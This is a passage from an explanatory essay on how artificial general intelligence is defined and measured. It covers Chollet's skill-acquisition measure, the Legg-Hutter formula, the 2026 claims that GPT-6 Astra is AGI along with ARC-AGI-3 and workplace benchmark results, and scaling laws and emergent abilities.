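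In March, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Morris and Shane Legg, published a fuller revision, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They argue that existing efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. They list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

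A tester would give the same unpublished tasks to the system and to a large sample of adults, with the same instructions and tools, then calculate the percentage of people the system outperformed on each faculty. These percentages form a profile rather than a single score. Burnell and colleagues don't specify which profile would count as AGI, but they write that falling behind humans on even one faculty would show that a system can't match the generality of human intelligence.

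This makes the standard stricter than in 2023, when "most" cognitive tasks were enough. But the standard is also easier in one way, because systems are now compared with a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education, not with people skilled at each task. A model could reason about contracts better than most of that sample and still do worse than most lawyers. Nobody can yet say how real systems would do, because the paper's profiles are hypothetical and good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition were still lacking.

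### Intelligence as efficient learning

All these tests measure what a system can do when tested. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that this is mostly the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. That skill is little evidence of how the system would handle a different task.

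People find it hard to see that skill at a task doesn't prove a machine is intelligent, because in humans such skill does show intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. A chess program may have no such ability. Its programmers used their own intelligence to make it. Chollet concludes that no task can demonstrate intelligence by itself, unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

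He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. It depends on four things:

- the scope of tasks under consideration;
- the system's priors, meaning whatever it knows before it starts to learn;
- its experience, such as training data or practice;
- how far the tasks differ from anything it has met before.

Two programs could start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but the first would score far higher on Chollet's measure.

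The definition provides a scale but no threshold for AGI, though one could set the threshold at learning as wide a range of tasks as people do, from as little experience. To make such comparisons with people fair, Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to require only prior knowledge close to what humans are born with. The visual puzzles in the Gemini example came from a version of ARC.

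The measure is hard to apply to a large language model because a tester would have to know what the model was trained on, which may include many puzzles and people's explanations of how to solve them.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, also helped to write down the most general definition of intelligence. He and Marcus Hutter had boiled some seventy definitions down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this into a formula:

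$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning the system under assessment, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its universal intelligence.
- $\mu$ is one environment. It has rules for what the agent observes and how much reward it receives after each action, and the rewards define the goal.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
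- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The score is the sum of the agent's expected rewards across all environments, with each reward multiplied by a weight. The weight halves with each extra bit of the environment's complexity. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

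Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule.

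Deep Blue would score very low on this measure because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and the machine would get almost no reward in the others. Even a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, since it could exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure computes $K$. Suppose a researcher has found a 500-bit program that describes an environment. To be sure that it is the shortest, she would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running when she checks, and no method can tell in every case whether a running program will eventually stop. Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but they acknowledge that building a usable test from the measure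 isn't straightforward.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. One reason to doubt the weights is that they don't depend on what people care about. An environment in which the agent only has to alternate between two buttons counts for vastly more than one as complicated as a hospital. Genewein and colleagues mention limiting the measure to tasks of present or future human interest. They use the measure only to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum, on which AGI and superintelligence are regions without sharp boundaries.

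Legg and Hutter's measure rewards learning, as Chollet's does, but it also gives full credit for built-in knowledge. If an agent started out with good strategies for thousands of simple environments, Chollet would count those strategies as priors and discount them.

### Were language models general from the start?

In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that ChatGPT and its rivals were already AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though it was slow and unreliable by later standards. The models could discuss any topic that people had written about online, perform many kinds of task, work with images as well as text, translate between dozens of languages, and learn a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt.

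Agüera y Arcas and Norvig base most of their argument on that last ability, in-context learning. They call a system narrow if it does only the tasks its engineers trained it for, however many there are. A language model can attempt any task a user can describe. They admit that the models invented citations and got simple arithmetic wrong, but think that fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence.

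Marcus replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), where he defined AGI as requiring resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. Morris and colleagues similarly argued that a model's generality isn't yet worth much if it can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong. They put the models of the time at the lowest level, Emerging AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have a good case that something new had happened, since no earlier program could take on tasks so freely. But most people who talk about AGI mean a system that at least matches an ordinary skilled adult, and a system could do that while still having many flaws. Agüera y Arcas has not retreated from his position. According to MIT's Poggio Lab, he argues in his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* that language models are real intelligence and not an imitation of it.

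Chollet's definition leads to a deeper objection, that a general system should be able to learn from little data. In-context learning seems to meet this standard, because a model may need only three examples of a new task. But people disagree about how to count the enormous amount of text the model was trained on beforehand. Defenders of current models can compare pretraining to evolution, which also equipped humans before any individual began to learn. This doesn't help much under Chollet's definition, which counts priors as well as experience. Success on tasks unlike anything in the training text would help, but it is difficult to establish when the text covers so much.

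### Doing the work without learning efficiently

Two hypothetical AI systems show the difference between having skills and learning new ones quickly. Developers trained the first on millions of worked examples from every office occupation. It outperforms nearly all professionals at today's tasks, but needs another million examples to learn each new kind of task. The second knows no law, accounting or medicine, but it can learn an unfamiliar board game in ten rounds or a company's filing system in an afternoon, and it remembers both afterward.

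The slow learner would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's work-based definition if it was on sale and cheap enough to run. Chollet would rate its intelligence as low. It would also fall short by the standards of Burnell and colleagues, who treat learning as a separate faculty, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would have to call it narrow because it does only what its engineers trained it to do.

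The fast learner doesn't meet any work-based definition of AGI on its first day, yet Chollet would rate it far above the other system. Neither system would score 100% under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires both the general knowledge of an educated adult and the ability to store more.

After some months of training, the fast learner could probably do an accountant's job, as a school leaver can, and would then start to meet the work-based definitions too. The slow learner could be useful for years in an office where the work hardly changed, but its developers would have to collect new examples each time the work changed.

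## Had AGI arrived by the end of 2026?

When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Neither gave a definition or a test. Astra meets the loosest of other people's written definitions and clearly fails the strictest, but people can reasonably disagree about whether it meets a few in between.

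### What Brockman, Altman and Huang claimed

Brockman's claim was softer than most headlines about it. According to an account of the briefing quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he thought it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". His personal opinion was "I think we're there", according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026), though he left readers to decide for themselves. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he was unsure which model would cross most people's threshold, but guessed it would be the previous one, Astra or the next one.

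Shortly before the release, Sam Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that he also considered AGI "sort of" here, or at least close, and saw no significance in declaring it. Altman and Brockman disagreed less than the quotations suggest, since both thought current models were close to AGI, which had no clear definition.

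Huang had already announced AGI in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* His definition then was modest. According to R&D World, he meant an agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. In September he offered no definition. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark scores and did not use the term AGI.

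### What the critics replied

Gary Marcus (2026) responded on the day of the launch with *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, which accepted reports that the model was a genuine advance. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated that Astra seemed to build them. But he didn't know how robust this ability was, and he expected Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world. He was harsher about Huang's post, which, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, he said contained "no evidence and no definitions".

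Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, but he gave no example. Such a failure would disqualify Astra under a definition of AGI that requires matching people at every task, but not under one that requires matching them at most tasks.

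Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it lacked a creative spark and did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster. The second point is a weak objection, because AGI only has to match people. The first is more relevant, because creativity is one thing Goertzel thinks he has and Astra doesn't. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than people, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better. No current language model comes close to that, but most definitions of AGI require far less.

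Other critics focused on motives. The Spanish AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras called the statements a marketing strategy to attract investment (*Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*), and Walsh thought OpenAI needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Both may be right about why executives say such things, but those motives don't determine whether Astra qualifies. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued that nobody could judge whether it does because no definition is stable enough. This seems too pessimistic, since several definitions are clear enough to check one at a time.

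### The games in ARC-AGI-3

Brockman's best evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains Chollet's puzzles, had announced in March. It replaces static puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions or a stated goal. A player has to work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning by trying actions and watching what changes, and then plan a way to win. Like the earlier puzzles, the games need only very basic knowledge, such as the idea of an object.

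ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and people could solve all of the games. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among players who finished it. The benchmark scores systems against this baseline, so a system that finds the answer by chance after thousands of moves gets little credit. This scoring makes the benchmark an unusually direct attempt to measure intelligence in Chollet's sense.

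In the spring, leading models could hardly play the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. About four months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

Both tests used the same model but differed in how much information it could carry from one move to the next. A program called a harness sends the model the game's current state and passes the model's move back to the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it wrote. The second harness used features that OpenAI had built for its own models. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations so that Astra could continue from earlier work.

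ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did before each answer:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored almost 97% even at the lowest setting. In the standard harness, it needed a lot of reasoning to score above 50%, probably because it had to work out the same things repeatedly without its earlier thoughts. This would also explain why the full set of games cost $17,000 to $24,000 with the memory features and $26,000 to $50,000 without them.

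Which score is fairer depends on what is being measured. The 99.9% score is a reasonable measure of the product, because customers use Astra with its memory features switched on and human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard harness runs every company's model under the same conditions and tests whether a model can select useful information to write down on its own. ARC Prize expects a future AGI to solve the games under those conditions, and Astra did not solve them.

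With the memory features and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. The replays show Astra inventing a shorthand for each game to record the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the next steps of its plan. In a further experiment with access to a code interpreter, it wrote small programs for itself, including one that predicted the movements of patrolling guards.

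Chollet put its cost at roughly $360 per game, according to Latent Space. By comparison, ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they completed it.

Before any model had scored well on the games, ARC Prize said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this about Astra. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover a narrow range of skills. Their rules never change, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a definite end. Learning to run a warehouse or calm an angry customer has none of those properties. The games also do not test whether a model retains what it learns. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still hesitate to call the model AGI, notes that Astra discards its shorthand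 after use and cannot build on it in later tasks.

So the ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence against the view that language models can only recombine what they have read, but much weaker evidence that Astra can learn everything a person can.

### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a scholarly association, assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) starts from the premise that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

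For some of the oldest proposals, the society had no results for Astra itself. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse as a person would, and for the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain from its design. Some other proposals need a body. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a machine has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, which a language model cannot do unless it is attached to a robot. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures whether a machine can do the jobs that people are paid for, so it is effectively a work-based definition of AGI.

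The society also warns against crediting one system with the achievements of another. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. The result shows a lot about what OpenAI can build but less about Astra, the model that Brockman and Huang were praising.

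One test in the comparison is based on a bet that Marcus made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was optimistic about AI progress. The bet covered ten agreed tasks, at 10:1 odds. According to the AGI Society, they specified that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, mastering almost any new video game within hours, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three others are writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, and making a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery, all with little or no human help.

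On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, an unsigned news summary, says that Marcus later credited Astra with one or two. Either count is far short of eight.

Forrester objects that several of these tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI, and the scoring supports this. A system that completed the other seven tasks would still need to produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery to pass, which hardly any human could do. Passing would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but a system could fail and still be as capable as most educated people.

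### Tests of paid computer work

Games and prizes say little about ordinary jobs. Several benchmarks try to measure these more directly by having a model operate software or complete professional assignments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes these scores:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's previous model) | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% | – |
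| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% | – |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% | 31.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, for comparison | 97.6% | 83.0% | 73.2% | 87.8% |

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can use ordinary computer programs. OpenAI ran only the tasks that work without internet access and gave credit for partly finished ones, so Astra's score of 72.6% is not the share of tasks it completed. Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with about 75 for the previous model. Agents' Last Exam consists of complex professional tasks. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (Wu Jiangfeng, 2026) describes AutomationBench as closer to real office processes. Astra's score was lowest on AutomationBench, but still more than double its predecessor's.

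These scores are all from early September and don't cover the models released between October and December. On one benchmark, a new model had more than doubled its predecessor's score, so results there could be very different three months later.

The scores don't measure how much of the economy's work AI can do, either. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, but nobody chose the exam's tasks as a representative sample of professionals' working hours. The scores also don't show how a median accountant or paralegal would have done on the same tasks, and most work-based definitions of AGI depend on that comparison.

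Two other benchmarks do compare AI with paid professionals. OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, tests models on assignments from 44 occupations. A model receives the instructions and the necessary files, and produces a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Experienced members of the occupation compare it with a human professional's work without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released a month later, uses 240 complete projects that freelancers had done for money. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

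At launch, the best model on GDPval equaled or beat the professional on just under half of the assignments. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. Both figures are from a year before Astra, so they don't show what the models of late 2026 can do. But they come from the same generation of AI, and the first is almost twenty times the second. Part of the gap comes from the subject matter, since the freelance projects include a lot of video, animation and 3D design. The rest probably comes from the difference between an assignment and a project.

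### Why do scores drop when tasks turn into jobs?

Whoever writes a well-specified task, such as a GDPval assignment, has already done part of the work by deciding what the client needs and selecting the relevant files. In a real job, an employee often has to find out that the request was not quite what the client wanted, or that a spreadsheet everyone uses has been wrong for months.

Errors also add up over a long job. Suppose, as a simplification, that a job consists of steps that each depend on the one before, and that a model gets each step right 99% of the time. Its chance of finishing 50 steps, and then 200, without a mistake is

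$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61, \qquad 0.99^{200} \approx 0.13.$$

The formula is too pessimistic about both people and good AI agents, because they notice and repair many of their mistakes. But it does show why a small difference in reliability can matter so much over a long project. Few employers would accept a 50% success rate from an accountant. Huxiu reports that Astra could work independently on tasks of about 12 hours at that rate, but only about 70 minutes if the required rate was 80%.

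Training methods probably widen the gap, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. A decision to warn a client about a risk nobody asked about is much harder to score, since the result may not be clear for a year. Astra's scores of 97.6% on very hard mathematics and 41.4% on office processes fit this explanation.

Some benchmark scores may also be too high because the model has seen similar material before. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. To check for familiarity, OpenAI built a version from flaws discovered in the previous three months, and Astra scored 39%. The newer flaws may be harder, so familiarity can't be assumed to explain the whole drop. The previous model scored only 5.5%, so much of the improvement was real. Before Astra, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had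 used *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* to accuse people who announce AGI of confusing benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. The ExploitBench results suggest that the scores exaggerate this flexibility but are still meaningful.

Jobs also last longer than any benchmark. An AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved requests for time off too readily and lost $62,000 in its first four months, according to Huxiu. One shop isn't much evidence, and plenty of new shops with human managers lose money. But an AI could probably answer a test question about whether a shop should pay its rent sensibly, while running this shop required it to remember the rent every month without being prompted, along with everything else.

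### A verdict for each definition

The verdicts below are for Astra, using the evidence from September 2026.

| Definition of AGI | Did Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: can attempt any task a user describes | Yes, and so did the models of 2023 |
| OpenAI's charter, computer work only | Unproven: no representative comparison with workers |
| OpenAI's charter, all paid work | Almost certainly not, because Astra does no physical work |
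| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI: median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Arguable, especially if learning new skills is optional |
| METR: vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including months-long projects | No: it was too unreliable even on tasks of a few hours |
| Forecasting Research Institute: beats the 90th percentile on 90% of tasks in every office occupation | No |
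| Grace and colleagues: every task, or every occupation | No: both include physical work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: all ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Very probably not, because of long-term memory |
| Burnell and colleagues: not behind people on any faculty | Very probably not, because of lasting learning |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as people | No, though it did so within the games |
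| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | No |

Some of these verdicts could change quickly. If reliability keeps improving, a model might soon meet METR's standard or the Forecasting Research Institute's, neither of which requires a robot. The same improvement would not be enough to meet Grace and colleagues' definitions. Long-term memory is harder to judge. OpenAI now lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work during long coding sessions, which may be enough for an employer. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this another workaround, since the model itself has not learned anything.

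Two of the verdicts are open to serious dispute. Under the charter, the question is whether Astra outperforms people at most computer work. Its results in mathematics, programming and the ARC games are evidence that it does, but its AutomationBench results are evidence against. Settling this would require giving Astra and ordinary employees assignments drawn at random from real working hours and having experts grade the results blind. Some of the assignments would have to be long, because the charter's definition includes "highly autonomous". The same experiment with skilled adults and a wider range of mental tasks would show whether Astra is a Competent AGI. Forrester's title gives one answer, that AGI is here but "just barely competent".

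If Astra qualifies as AGI under one of these looser definitions, it was probably not the only model to do so, or the first. In OpenAI's own table, three of Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The best of them, Fable 5.1, scored 65.7 to Astra's 61.2, and GPT-5.6 Sol was only 0.3 points behind Astra. Brockman's guess that the previous model might already have been AGI is easier to defend than Huang's claim that AGI arrived with Astra.

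## What does more computing power buy, and how long can it keep growing?

Whether later models meet the definitions of AGI that GPT-6 Astra failed will depend partly on how much more computing power developers can add and how much it improves their models. Researchers have measured how a model's prediction error falls as training runs get larger, and they know roughly how fast chips and algorithms have improved and spending has grown. They know much less about which abilities a model gains when its error falls by a given amount.

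### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or the compute that went into training it. The best-known early ones come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text. For each one they measured the loss, which is the error per token averaged over a large body of text. The loss fell smoothly with more parameters, more data or more compute, as long as the other ingredients weren't in short supply. The shape of the network hardly mattered. For compute spent as efficiently as possible, the law is

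$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

where $C$ is the training compute and $C_0$ is a constant that cancels out in any comparison between two models. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$ times the compute, or about a million times.

A model's loss falls predictably as computing power grows, but further gains require very large increases in computing power. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening across more than six orders of magnitude, though they pointed out that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

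Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built that floor into their formula. They trained over 400 models and fitted

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.
- $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can know for certain which city a stranger will name after "I grew up in".
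- $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size.
- $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.
- $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that, like $E$, come from fitting the formula to the results.

The published constants turned out to be slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, recovered 240 of the data points by reading the colors of the dots in one of the paper's charts. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding made the fit worse. Their corrected version is

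$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

The loss here is in nats, which use natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

The formula shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger network and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model, so that ten times the compute would go to a model 5.5 times larger trained on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, but used more than four times as much text and about the same compute. The table applies the corrected formula to both models and to a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's size and training data, which would need 100 times the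 compute.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.8172 | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 | 0.0366 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.1321 | 0.0752 | 0.0324 |
| **Predicted total** | **1.9996** | **1.9739** | **1.8862** |

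All three models are well beyond the sizes in the original experiments, so these are extrapolations. They suggest that about 92% of Chinchilla's loss was unavoidable. A hundred times more compute would lower the total loss by only 4%, but would remove more than half of the avoidable part. Kaplan's formula, which assumes no unavoidable loss, predicts a 21% fall for the same increase in compute. The two groups used different text, so the totals aren't strictly comparable, but the gap shows how much a long extrapolation depends on the choice of formula.

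Scaling laws also depend on how researchers run the experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the schedule for shrinking the adjustments made to a model during training. Kaplan and colleagues had not matched that schedule to the length of each run. For about two years, companies built models that were too large for their data. Many now deliberately train smaller models on more data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a smaller model trained on far more text is cheaper to run afterward.

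### Why do small falls in loss matter?

Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 1.3% below Gopher's. Yet it did better across a wide range of tests, and beat Gopher by more than seven points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. (Chinchilla also used a slightly better training algorithm, so the data doesn't deserve all the credit.)

The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with ability. Some are easy for any decent model, like the "of" in "the United States of America", and others are impossible to guess, like a stranger's phone number. Only a small minority depend on getting a calculation or an inference right, so a model could become much better at arithmetic while its average loss barely moved.

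Small gains in accuracy on each token also compound over a long answer. If any wrong token ruins a 100-token answer, a model with 90% accuracy per token gets the whole answer right about three times in 100,000. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. The odds are better in practice because there are usually many correct ways to phrase an answer. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) uses the same calculation to explain why smooth progress on single tokens can look like a sudden jump on whole tasks, with sharper jumps for longer answers.

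### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. According to the paper, such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. If this is right, an ability that today's models lack could appear with the next tenfold increase in compute or never appear, and we couldn't tell which from the scaling curve.

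Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such jumps come from how researchers score tests. A test that gives credit only for perfect answers will show no progress while a model goes from hopeless to nearly right. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) gives an example in which nineteen models took a test of reasoning in several steps. Models with less training compute scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above a certain amount of compute. But when the researchers scored each step separately, a trend line from the weaker models correctly predicted how the stronger ones would do on every step except the last. In one part of the test, the last step was simple division, which is hardly a new ability. The most likely explanation is that the weaker models' earlier mistakes had piled up by the time they reached it.

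Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested this explanation on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. They measured how much probability a model gave to the right answer, which can rise gradually, instead of marking answers right or wrong. Even by this measure, performance stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, then improved. They therefore suggest defining emergence by a model's loss rather than its size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, likewise reports that gradual scoring smooths out some jumps but not all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews a third explanation, that many of these abilities are really in-context learning showing up in different tests.

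Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a network when an ability appears. They used small public models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten versions of each size that differed only in their random starting values. One task was to continue a repeating sequence of numbers. The probability a model gave to the right number stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped within a short stretch of training. The timing of the jump varied randomly between versions of the same size. It came earlier on average in larger models, and some of the smallest never made the jump.

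The leap coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to others. Parts of the network that had spread their attention evenly began to concentrate it on the relevant earlier tokens. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the later attention patterns into a version of the model from before the leap, that version could do most of the task. This is strong evidence of a real internal change, at least for simple tasks in small models. Such leaps are also compatible with smooth scaling laws. If thousands of skills each appear abruptly but at different times, the average error across all of them can still fall smoothly.

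Both sides therefore seem partly right. Some jumps are real, but others disappear with better scoring, and forecasters who score partial progress should get more warning of those. An employer may not care about the difference, because a legal brief with one invented case is useless even if every other sentence is fine.

### What a lower loss does not predict

A researcher can use the formulas to estimate the loss of a model nobody has trained yet. But none of the formulas contains a term for abilities, so the researcher has to guess what a model with that loss could do.

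An estimate from 2023 shows how far off such forecasts can be. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, presented the debate as a dialogue between an invented Believer and Skeptic. The Skeptic extrapolated from scaling curves, admitting that they were "handwavy", and concluded that an AI able to write a scientific paper would take $10^{35}$ operations to train. A million of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about three million years for that. Yet in 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, OpenAI used AI to generate hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. The Skeptic had assumed that developers would keep scaling pretraining alone, and had no reliable way to convert loss into ability.

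The Skeptic also made the better point that language models already beat people at predicting the next token, so lower loss matters only if it brings broader ability. The Believer replied that benchmark scores had risen with scale, but the Skeptic thought those benchmarks mostly tested memory. This exchange is about whether scaling leads to AGI, not whether the curve will continue. Patel thought a model at the unavoidable loss $E$ would be smart enough to automate most cognitive work. Nobody can check this because nobody has such a model. A model 92% of the way there by total loss could still be far from it in ability.

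### Reinforcement learning levels off

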